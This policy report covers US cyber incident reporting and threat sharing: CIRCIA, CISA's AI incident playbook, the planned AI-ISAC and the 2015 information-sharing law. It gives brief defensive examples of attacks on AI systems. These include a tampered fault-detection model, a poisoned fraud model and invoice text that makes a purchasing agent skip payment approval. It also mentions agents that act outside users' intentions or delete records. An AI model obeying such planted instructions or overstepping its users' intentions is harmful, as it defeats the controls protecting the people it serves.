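Companies often don't report attacks when reporting is voluntary. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces CIRCIA to concerns that followed the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks, when the government still relied on voluntary cooperation.

In 2022, the FBI secretly entered the network of the Hive ransomware gang and could see whom the gang had attacked. Only about 20% of those victims had reported a problem to law enforcement. One gang's victims may not be typical, but few other estimates of underreporting compare reports with the attackers' own records.

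Companies may also hide the worst attacks. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied listed American companies in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders revealed an attack that a company had withheld, compared with 0.7% when companies disclosed attacks themselves. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, so the gap probably overstates the difference in severity.

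Some evidence suggests that compulsory disclosure reduces harm. In the early 2000s, American states began requiring companies to tell people when their personal data was stolen. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that these laws cut identity theft from such breaches by 6.1% on average. The effect is modest, and the laws informed consumers rather than other companies' security teams. Reports to CISA could reduce harm by more or less than this, depending on how quickly the agency turned them into warnings.

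Opponents of compulsory reporting have strong evidence of duplication. A Homeland Security review in 2023 counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. A listed bank hit by ransomware may have to tell its federal regulator within 36 hours and investors within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. It may also have to notify state officials and customers, and CIRCIA would require a report to CISA as well. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes the same problem for power and water utilities, which report to agencies with different deadlines and definitions. Ampyx is a consultancy that advises such companies, but the federal count supports its complaint.

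Officials can reduce this duplication and still require reports. CIRCIA lets a company skip a separate filing if it has already sent substantially the same information to another federal agency on a similar timetable, but only if CISA and that agency have an agreement. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

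Earlier rules also led to defensive reporting, in which companies file mainly to protect themselves. After the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, Britain's data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. In about a third of these calls, callers decided after talking to staff that they did not need to report the breach. The regulator complained that some companies reported too much because they thought it safer than saying nothing.

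In December 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents to investors. Many companies used the new form before deciding whether an incident was material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked them to report such cases under a different heading. A month before the rule took effect, the ransomware gang AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims had failed to disclose the gang's attack.

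The evidence that mandatory reporting makes companies less candid is weaker. Lawyers have reason to remove anything from a report that could help a plaintiff, and engineers may write less freely if a fine is possible. But SEC disclosures are public, whereas CIRCIA reports will go confidentially to CISA, and the law limits regulators' use of them against the company. The SEC's experience is therefore a better guide to premature filing than to how openly companies will write to CISA.

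Mandatory reporting seems most useful for finding out that an attack has happened and which product or system it affected. A company can state those facts in a short notice, and an agency can check whether it sent one. It is harder to require the details that would help another bank recognise a poisoned model, such as the pattern of planted payments, because they emerge slowly and only the victim's staff may understand them. The Cyber Resilience Act partly allows for this by requiring a brief warning first and a full account later.

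Reports help only if someone acts on them. In its 2024 proposal, CISA forecast about 210,000 reports over 11 years, and it has since faced deep staff cuts. CIRCIA requires the agency to publish anonymised findings every quarter, which would give companies something in return for reporting.

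## CISA's playbook for sharing AI incidents and the planned AI center

Few laws yet require companies to report attacks on AI systems, so officials mostly have to ask for the information. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) was the first federal procedure for sharing it, and lists voluntary steps for companies that find an attack or a vulnerability. Six months later, the Trump administration called for a permanent center to exchange warnings about AI security. As of early December 2026, that center does not appear to have opened.

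### The exercises behind the playbook

CISA developed the playbook through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the program it founded in 2021 to work with companies and other agencies. The work began with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented emergency.

In June 2024, more than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for the federal government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents. CISA's list of participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Scale AI, along with the FBI, the NSA and the Justice and Defense departments. Several smaller firms on the list, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI, sold products for securing AI.

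Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) described the scenario, in which hackers bypassed an AI agent that an organisation had customised to defend its email system. The participants worked through the attack in three modules, practising how to share information and limit the damage. The scenario suited an information-sharing exercise because no single participant would have had all the facts. The organisation's staff could see which emails got through, but they might have needed the maker of the underlying model to explain why the agent had let them through.

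CISA named no bank, hospital or utility among the participants in June. It invited companies that use AI in critical sectors to the second exercise, held in September 2024 at Scale AI's headquarters in San Francisco. The exercise simulated an incident in the financial sector, and these companies and the AI developers used it to test a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. CISA wanted to learn how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages, and what they and the government need from each other. CISA has published the aims and the scenarios, which other organisations can reuse, but the playbook is the main public record of what the participants learned.

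### What counts as an AI incident

CISA published the playbook on January 14, 2025, six days before President Trump began his second term. The FBI, the NSA, foreign agencies and AI companies contributed to it.

An event that endangers, or is about to endanger, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system counts as an AI cybersecurity incident if nobody had the legal authority to cause it. The definition also covers events that endanger other systems the AI enabled or created, or information stored on any of these systems.

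A company can therefore report an incident before any damage occurs. A hospital that catches an intruder about to copy the weights of its scan-reading model has an incident to report. The slow poisoning of a bank's fraud model, which most reporting laws miss, would probably count too, because it corrupts the model. A scan-reading model that makes mistakes because its maker trained it badly would not count, since nobody attacked it.

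The definition also leaves out most attacks made with AI, which the victim would report as ordinary break-ins.

### From a report to a warning

A company can report an attack through CISA's voluntary incident form. If it has found a vulnerability but no attack, it can use CISA's process for coordinated disclosure. CISA's checklist of useful details includes what happened, how the company noticed, and which models, data and other systems the attacker reached. CISA also asks for traces of the attacker, such as internet addresses or harmful prompts, and for any fixes the company has tried. A company can leave out whatever it doesn't know or doesn't want to share.

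CISA then combines the report with others, checks and analyses it, removes details that identify the sender, and adds information from other sources. It uses the result to choose a defensive action, such as warning other companies, agencies or state and local governments. For a complicated incident, it can open a separate channel for the organisations involved or arrange a meeting between their analysts.

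Companies would send very little if they lost control of it on arrival. CISA therefore uses the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that security teams around the world attach to sensitive information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the protocol. The sender chooses one of these labels:

- Red: only the people who receive the information directly may have it.
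- Amber+Strict: recipients may share it inside their own organisation with people who need to know.
- Amber: recipients may also share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- Green: recipients may share it within their wider community, but not on public channels.
- Clear: anyone may have it.

A recipient who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. Green can allow wide sharing, because a community can include all the security professionals in a country. A sender should assume that a determined attacker could get hold of a Green warning.

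CISA requires all JCDC members, including those in government, to respect Traffic Light Protocol labels. But the protocol is a convention with no penalties of its own, and the main risk for someone who leaks an Amber report is not receiving future ones. Companies therefore look for legal protection elsewhere, mainly in the 2015 law on sharing threat information.

### A tampered model at a power company

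Suppose a power company buys a model that detects faults on its lines. The model receives current and voltage readings from sensors and alerts the control room when they suggest a cracked insulator or a branch touching a wire. A repair crew then happens to find a cracked insulator that the model should have flagged days earlier.

An engineer runs the model on last year's readings. It still catches nearly every fault on most of the network, but now misses almost all of them around two substations. The engineer then checks the model file, which the company downloaded from the supplier's own update server 11 days ago. Its digital fingerprint doesn't match the one the supplier provided, so somebody has replaced the file.

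The company restores the previous version of the model, saves the bad file and its logs, and calls the supplier, which knows who else uses the model. It then prepares a report to CISA, whose definition of an incident covers this case because somebody altered the model without permission. If the fingerprints had matched, the supplier might have trained a bad update, which the company would have raised as a quality complaint rather than reported as an attack.

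The company doesn't have to give the whole report one label. It could divide the contents like this:

| What the company sends | Label | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Network diagram of the two substations | Red | The CISA analysts who receive it |
| Company's name, the altered model and the access logs | Amber+Strict | CISA staff who need them |
| How the model fails, and a test that reveals the tampering | Amber | Also organisations CISA helps to protect that need to know, such as other users of the model |
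| Fingerprint of the altered file | Green | Security staff across the power industry |
| Advice to check fingerprints before installing updates | Clear | Anyone |

CISA would probably treat this report as urgent because the attacker seems to have chosen two particular substations. Its analysts could confirm the fault by running the company's test, then search earlier reports for the same altered file. Perhaps a gas company reported a strange update from the same supplier a week earlier but didn't think it was important. CISA could then warn both industries without naming either company.

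Removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity. If only six power companies use this version of the model and one suddenly switches back to the old version, the others can guess who reported. The company may accept the risk of being identified by the other five, but not by journalists or its customers' lawyers.

The strict labels can also delay help from other agencies. Read literally, Amber+Strict prevents CISA from passing the altered model to the NSA, whose specialists might recognise the attacker's methods, until the company agrees. The company could give that permission in advance. It could also report directly to the FBI, which can investigate the break-in at the supplier, and to the power industry's own ISAC, which can reach other utilities quickly. The company may also be required to report to the Energy Department, and the voluntary report doesn't replace that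 one.

### Signs that companies use the playbook

When CISA released the playbook, it urged its partners to build the process into their own response plans and to send feedback. An opinion article in CyberScoop said the industry was already implementing the playbook, praised the checklist, and said to expect regular updates during the year. NIST used the playbook's definition for its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents.

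These signs of interest don't show that any company's report helped others avoid an attack. Some successes may not be public, because CISA removes names and a company that labels its report Amber doesn't want publicity. CISA could still publish how many AI incidents companies report each year and how long it takes to send a warning, without identifying anyone. CISA has moved its press release about the playbook into an archive of material that may be out of date, but that label doesn't apply to the playbook itself.

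### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than the playbook by calling for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security would set up the center with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president. The center would share information about AI security threats across all critical sectors.

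Most ISACs serve a single industry. The AI-ISAC would be the first to focus on a technology instead, Cybersecurity Dive reported. AI companies would probably use it to compare threats and brief the government, which could then warn infrastructure operators about attacks made with AI, such as more convincing phishing emails and malicious software that acts by itself, and about flaws in AI models that attackers could exploit.

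A center for one technology could help in cases like the altered fault-detection model. The power industry's ISAC can warn other power companies, but the same supplier may sell similar models to pipelines and water utilities, which belong to other centers. A center that tracked AI suppliers could reach all of these customers at once. But CISA can already warn several sectors, so the AI-ISAC would add the most if AI companies told it things they don't tell CISA.

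IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* took the proposal as a sign that the administration valued threat sharing, but argued for using existing centers. IT-ISAC serves the technology industry and has an interest in keeping AI companies as members. The food industry's history gives the paper's argument some support, because its second center started inside IT-ISAC after the first had closed. AI companies could also start with a group inside IT-ISAC and create a separate organisation only if enough of them took part.

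### Why the center was delayed

Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, explained the delay at an industry event on February 3, 2026. He described the plan as a "pre-decisional memo" with several options still open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He gave no launch date. Officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership, and they didn't want to duplicate something the private sector already had.

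Andersen also worried that if the government designed the center badly, companies might later build "a separate, parallel group" duplicating its work, Cybersecurity Dive reported. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* similarly reported that he wanted the center to coordinate with industry's efforts rather than run alongside them.

Deciding who should lead the center is difficult because companies usually run ISACs themselves, while the Action Plan assigned a government department to create this one. An AI developer might hesitate to describe the theft of its model to a center run by officials, especially while Congress is considering new rules for AI. But a center run only by AI companies could leave out the hospitals and utilities that need its warnings, and it couldn't draw on secret intelligence.

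Caution was reasonable in February, but it's harder to justify ten months later. More than 16 months have passed since the Action Plan, and other federal projects have begun similar work. The White House first opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for AI cyber threats (CyberScoop, *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure organisations, AI firms and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). If the AI-ISAC opens, it will have to explain to companies why they should send it reports that two other federal bodies might also want.

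### A private center with the same name

A body called the AI-ISAC already exists, but it isn't the one in the Action Plan. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced it on October 22, 2025, three months after the plan came out. It is based at the International Association of Certified ISAOs, at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. ISAOs, or information sharing and analysis organisations, are a broader category than ISACs and don't have to belong to a particular sector.

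The announcement described the new body as a "beacon of collaboration" and invited people to a free webinar the next day. Andersen's remarks in February 2026 show that the government's center was still only planned more than three months after this launch. Because the two share a name, a utility invited by "the AI-ISAC" might assume that Homeland Security runs the center and send details meant only for the government. Before sharing anything, the utility should ask who runs the center, who will see its reports and which sharing rules apply.

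### CISA's staff and leadership

CISA has far fewer people to handle reports than when it wrote the playbook. It lost about a third of its workforce to layoffs and voluntary departures in the first year of the second Trump administration, according to MeriTalk. More than a thousand people left, including many of its leading experts on AI security (Cybersecurity Dive). The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, noted that the White House's latest budget proposal would cut a further $700 million.

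The agency has started hiring again. Andersen, now its acting director, said at least 250 people had tentative job offers and were waiting for steps such as security clearances. If all 250 joined, they would replace only about a quarter of those who left. CISA is also looking for generalists who "can pivot from day to day", Andersen said (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

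That's a sensible way to cover 16 sectors with a small staff. A generalist could judge how urgent the power company's report is, remove the company's name and call the supplier. But a specialist would have to work out what the attacker changed inside the model and whether the same method would work on other models. CISA could ask the NSA or CAISI for help, but the company's labels might slow this down.

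CISA has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office, the Brennan Center found, and the administration has forced out nearly all of the agency's senior career officials. An acting director can run the agency day to day but has less standing in disputes with other departments. Companies also lose the officials they used to call. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with, and that the remaining staff seemed less free to work with industry than before. This is one person's account, but the playbook relies on this kind of contact.

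Two other sources told Axios that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new task force. Experts warned that without the agency, the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be doing more in private than these accounts suggest. It co-wrote the October guidance on misbehaving AI agents and shares several tasks under the June executive order. Andersen has insisted that the agency is ready for a leading role.

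On November 12, nearly two years after the playbook was released, the task force discussed how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to report attacks made with AI. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) relayed this from Reuters.

### The states' center

State and local governments run many water systems, emergency services and public hospitals, so they need the same warnings. Their center is the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), part of the nonprofit Center for Internet Security. Federal funding kept its services free to them for about two decades. After the March 2025 cuts, CISA ended its remaining funding agreement on September 30, and MS-ISAC began charging for membership.

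A large state can easily pay the fee, but a town with one computer technician may decide it can't, even though such towns benefit most from outside analysts. If enough small towns leave, the center will hear about fewer attacks, and its warnings will become less useful to the remaining members.

The Center for Internet Security announced a pilot with OpenAI in September 2026 to provide some of the missing help. State and local governments and infrastructure organisations will use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities and decide which to fix first (StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026)). Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026), so a tool that sorts hundreds of flaws by urgency could save them a lot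 of time. The tool can't alert a town to an attack on a neighbouring county's water system unless someone in that county reports it.

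## Legal protection for companies that share

CISA's playbook works only if companies choose to report. A company that finds an intruder usually calls its lawyers early, and they often advise it to tell outsiders no more than the law requires.

A company that reports an attack takes on legal risks, most of which it could avoid by saying nothing. Suppose the power company with the tampered fault-detection model reports the attack, and a branch touching a wire later starts a fire near one of the two substations. Homeowners who sue will ask for every message about the model. A jury could see an engineer's hasty remark that someone should have checked the file sooner, even if the remark was wrong. A regulator could open an investigation. If the company shared its lawyers' analysis, it might lose the legal privilege that normally keeps such advice out of court. Companies that exchange information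 with competitors also have to consider antitrust law.

Industry groups and many lawmakers argued in 2025 that fear of lawsuits and investigations keeps companies from describing attacks, according to Axios' *Congress puts up last-minute roadblocks for cyber threat info-sharing* (2025).

### What the 2015 law protects

Congress tried to reduce these risks with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law allows, but does not require, companies and state and local governments to share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other and with the federal government.

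A cyber threat indicator, under the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024), is information necessary to describe or identify any of the following:

- suspicious probing of a system for weaknesses
- a vulnerability, or a way to exploit one or defeat a security control
- a way to trick a legitimate user into helping an attacker
- an intruder's remote control of a system
- the harm from an incident, including a description of stolen information
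- any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless another law forbids its disclosure

A defensive measure is a technique, device or other means of detecting, preventing or mitigating a known or suspected threat or vulnerability. The power company's test for the tampered model would probably qualify. The law excludes measures that enter or damage other people's systems without their consent, so a program that broke into the attacker's computer to delete stolen files would not qualify.

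The law defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the system or its information. Congress excluded actions that the First Amendment protects and those that only violate a consumer's terms of service. The law names industrial control systems, so a water utility's pump controllers are covered. Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), however, lists the technology that runs physical equipment among the things the definitions don't explicitly capture.

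Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, or use software that does so. A bank that shares a forged invoice can keep the forger's email address and the harmful attachment, but it should delete the name of an unrelated customer. The U.S. Code's *§ 1503. Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* bases this duty on what the company knows at the time of sharing, so a company can lawfully share personal details that nobody there has noticed.

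In return, the law reduces five risks, each with an important limit.

| Risk | Protection | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit over the sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | Victims can still sue over the break-in |
| Antitrust claim | Companies may exchange indicators and measures and help each other against threats | No exchange of prices, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Public-records request | Agencies must withhold the indicators and measures | Other parts of a report may need a separate exemption |
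| Regulatory action | Governments may not use the information to regulate lawful activities | They may use it in developing cybersecurity rules |
| Loss of legal privilege | Giving the information to the federal government waives no privilege | The clause does not mention giving it to other companies |

The U.S. Code's *§ 1505. Protection from liability* gives companies strong but narrow protection from lawsuits. The homeowners could not sue the power company for sending CISA an indicator, but they could sue over the fire and look for evidence elsewhere. To be protected when it shares with the federal government, the company generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's process, though it may discuss a threat with its own regulator. If it told only the FBI, it would break no law but might not be protected.

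Companies may also run defensive measures on their own systems, but the law's section on lawsuits covers only monitoring and sharing. The Congressional Research Service and the law firm Wiley, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describe the protection more broadly. If a bank installed another bank's filter and the filter blocked customers' legitimate payments, the law's text would not clearly stop those customers from suing.

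A town's water utility counts as a "private entity" under the U.S. Code (2017), so it gets the same immunity as a company. Companies that receive an indicator must respect lawful limits the sender places on its use, which gives the Traffic Light labels some legal backing.

### Four tests of the definitions

The Congressional Research Service notes that the law does not specifically address AI. How well the law's definitions fit depends on what a company wants to share.

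An attacker's network address is clearly an indicator. If the attacker used it to probe the power company's network or control a program there, the address helps identify activities on the list. The address may belong to a family whose hacked router the attacker used. The company can still share the address because it relates directly to the threat, but it should remove the family's name if it knows it.

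A malicious instruction hidden in a document will usually qualify as well. For example, an invoice might contain text that makes a bank's AI purchasing agent skip the approval step for large payments. That step is a security control, so the text reveals a method of defeating one, whether or not the agent counts as a "user" whom the attacker tricked. The case is weaker if the instruction only makes a chatbot praise a product, because that may not defeat any security control.

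It is unclear whether the law protects companies that share the fingerprint of a poisoned dataset. Other companies can compare the fingerprint with their own files to find the same dataset, so it resembles the signatures that the law counts as defensive measures. If an intruder altered the dataset on a supplier's server, the fingerprint very probably qualifies for protection.

But the definitions do not settle whether poisoning data is "unauthorized" when the attacker does not break in. For example, he might post false text on his own website and wait for an AI developer to collect it. He has permission to edit the site, and the First Amendment may protect what he writes, but the developer could reply that it never authorised anyone to corrupt its model. The criminal ring that slowly poisons a bank's fraud model raises the same problem, because it uses only its own accounts.

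The law generally doesn't cover a report that a model misbehaved with no attacker involved. If poor training makes a hospital's scan-reading model miss tumors, for example, that doesn't count under the law or CISA's playbook, because nobody has made an unauthorized effort against the system. The law does cover misbehavior that reveals a vulnerability, because a vulnerability is an indicator even if nobody has exploited it. The hospital could therefore report that certain files make the model ignore its access limits. The law also covers "anomalous activity" that appears to indicate a vulnerability, which helps a company that does not yet know what went wrong.

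The government's October 2026 guidance nevertheless asks organisations to report AI agents that act outside their users' intentions. If an agent deletes a company's records by mistake, the company can't count on the 2015 law to protect it when it reports the incident.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat intelligence. He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires but wants Congress to update them, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). His example is distillation, which copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. This is hard to classify because the copier may only have broken the terms of service.

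Daniel would first renew the law unchanged for a few years, so that Congress has time to revise it. Lawfare (2025) also preferred a simple renewal. Changing the definitions now could delay a bill that already has trouble passing, but leaving them alone keeps companies unsure whether they are protected when they share information about the AI attacks they understand least. Wiley's lawyers suggest that companies in doubt look for other protection, such as contract terms.

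### Short extensions and a deadline in December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 originally ran until September 30, 2025, and then lapsed for six weeks. A funding bill revived it on November 12 and extended it to January 30, 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). After another short gap, President Trump signed an extension on February 3 that applied retroactively from the original expiry date and ran to September 30, 2026 (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The next stopgap funding bill extended the law to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

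As of December 8, 2026, the law was due to expire on Friday, December 11, unless it was extended. That day, the House introduced a bipartisan bill to fund the government through March 19, 2027 and extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

The law's expiry clause in the U.S. Code preserves protection for information that companies shared before a lapse. Protection for information shared during a lapse was less certain, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) told companies to check immediately whether they could continue sharing. The February extension appears to cover the earlier gaps as well, but companies deciding whether to share in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would do this.

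Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. He wants Congress to forbid officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech, and he accuses the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) of having threatened free speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the agency with the law, which is also known as CISA. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work on disinformation had limited free speech.

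The Trump administration shares some of Paul's criticism of the agency but wants a straightforward renewal of the law. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, so defenders needed legal certainty to share information quickly. The House version of the annual defense bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate version does not.

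The prospects for a long-term extension should improve in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, to lead the committee. Until Congress passes one, companies have to plan for another lapse every few months.

### The end of CIPAC and the start of ANCHOR-CI

The 2015 law protects particular pieces of information, but executives and officials also need to discuss broader weaknesses. From 2006 they did so through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), in which each sector had one council of companies and trade associations and another of government agencies. CIPAC was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires such groups to meet in public and release their records. A utility could therefore tell officials about a weakness, such as an unprotected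 control room, without making it public.

The Department of Homeland Security ended CIPAC in March 2025, under Secretary Kristi Noem, as it closed many of its advisory bodies. Officials gave little explanation beyond suggesting that the council wasn't flexible enough for current threats. Several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

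The replacement was largely ready in early 2026, but turmoil in the department's leadership delayed it. On June 30 the department announced the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has four types of council:

- Sector councils keep CIPAC's pairing of industry and government groups.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats and dependencies that affect several sectors.
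- Industry councils serve businesses that span sectors or fit none of them.
- Regional councils deal with local risks.

Under ANCHOR-CI, an AI supplier that sells to both hospitals and power companies could fit on a cross-sector or industry council. CIPAC's structure had less obvious room for such a company. CISA manages ANCHOR-CI, approves proposed members and can appoint others. According to HIPAA Journal, the private councils chose their own representatives under CIPAC. CISA could use its power to bring in small or rural operators that trade associations overlook, but that power also lets officials influence who speaks for an industry. ANCHOR-CI will run for two years, and the department can renew it any number of times.

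The new system is also exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its councils can meet privately. But industry groups say it lacks the liability protection that companies had under CIPAC. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC said industry leaders had relied on that protection when they talked candidly about vulnerabilities. Jennifer Lyn Walker of WaterISAC, the water sector's center, called the missing protection and the limited terms "concerning" but hoped the councils would restore cooperation (WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration*).

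It isn't clear how much legal protection the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) gave companies beyond confidentiality. A department can close a meeting to the public, but generally only Congress can bar private lawsuits. Companies still acted as if CIPAC made them safer, and a general counsel who feels less safe will send a more cautious executive to the meeting.

The government has not yet addressed this complaint directly. It justifies the exemption from open-meeting rules by citing the sensitivity of the subject in its notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the framework a "game changer", and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it would ensure that partners' voices "are heard and their needs are met" (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI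 Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

In February, FDD (2026), a Washington research group, had urged the department to explain how the new protections would compare with CIPAC's. It also wanted Congress to renew the 2015 law for the long term, to give the councils a firmer legal basis. Renewal would help more when a company shares an attacker's address at a meeting than when an executive admits that the company has postponed security work to save money, because that admission may not count as an indicator or a defensive measure under the law.

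### Does protection lead to useful sharing?

The best counts come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that CISA's parent department created in 2016 to carry out the 2015 law. Participants connect to a federal server that sends indicators in a form security software can read, so a bank's firewall could block a malicious address without waiting for an analyst to read a warning.

In September 2024, the Homeland Security inspector general reported that sharing through CISA's threat information service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. CISA had no adequate plan to recruit and keep participants. The Record reported that the agency had spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022 but could not account for the spending in detail. A follow-up audit, DHS OIG's *CISA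 Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), extended the counts to 2024.

| Year | Indicators and measures shared | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,732,389 | 33 | 155 |
| 2020 | 12,041,366 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9,888,099 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 809,844 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1,052,596 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10,281,582 | 18 | 87 |

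The legal protections were in force throughout these years, so they can't explain such large swings. Most of the fall in 2022 came after one federal agency, which had supplied about nine million items, stopped sharing, and an agency does not need immunity from customers' lawsuits. The recovery in 2024 also depended on a single participant, a private cybersecurity platform that supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. The number of participants was still 65% below its 2020 peak.

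Millions of indicators may also be of little use if they are old or lack context. An earlier audit by DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving information quality. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied. Those ten found the service useful, but people who had lost interest in it were probably less likely to reply.

Daniel told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing despite the lapses and the lack of a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. Existing members of a sharing group already have contracts, working software and colleagues they trust, so a gap of a few weeks may not change their habits. Daniel also said that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he blamed on cuts to staff and money.

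The end of CIPAC seems to have had a larger effect, since some sectors stopped raising sensitive subjects with the government. Legal protection may matter more for frank conversations than for automatic exchanges of network addresses. But the companies lost their usual meetings at the same time as their protection, so the two effects can't be separated. The evidence suggests that protection makes it easier for companies to share but gives them little reason to do so, and that receiving useful warnings in return probably gives them a stronger one.

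### The civil-liberties objection

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason to be careful when it shares customers' data, and broad immunity weakens that reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, privacy and the government's use of the information were the main concerns when Congress debated the law, and worries about the law's powers led Congress to give it an expiry date.

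The U.S. Code lets the government use shared indicators for purposes beyond computer security. It may use them to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, or to a serious threat to a child. It may also use them to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Critics can therefore object that a program for defending networks also gives investigators information they might otherwise need a court order to obtain. The exemption from public-records laws makes it harder for outsiders to check how the government uses that information.

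The objection is stronger for AI because the evidence of an attack on a chatbot may be a long conversation that includes someone's medical or financial details, whereas a network address reveals little about most people. A company could describe the harmful instruction without sending the whole conversation, and the duty to share only what is "necessary" supports doing so. But staff under time pressure may find it easier to send everything.

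Supporters reply that the law requires companies to remove unrelated personal data, limits what the government may do with the rest and makes agencies follow privacy guidelines. Recent inspector general reviews have found no illegal sharing of personal information. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the law allows a company to share personal details it failed to recognise. The 2025 audit also sampled only 34 of the more than 11 million items shared in 2023 and 2024, so it could easily have missed a rare violation.

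Congress could narrow the immunity, for example by denying it to companies that ignore obvious personal data. But vague exceptions would give lawyers a new reason to advise against sharing. A clear rule requiring companies to remove names and unrelated text from AI conversations before sharing them would probably protect people better and be easier to follow.

### Antitrust law and AI developers

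AI developers compete for customers, so meetings between their security teams can raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 law exempts them from federal antitrust law, and from state antitrust laws consistent with it, when they exchange threat indicators and defensive measures or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. For example, if an attacker used hidden instructions to steal data through one company's AI agent, that company could send the instructions to a rival and explain how to block them.

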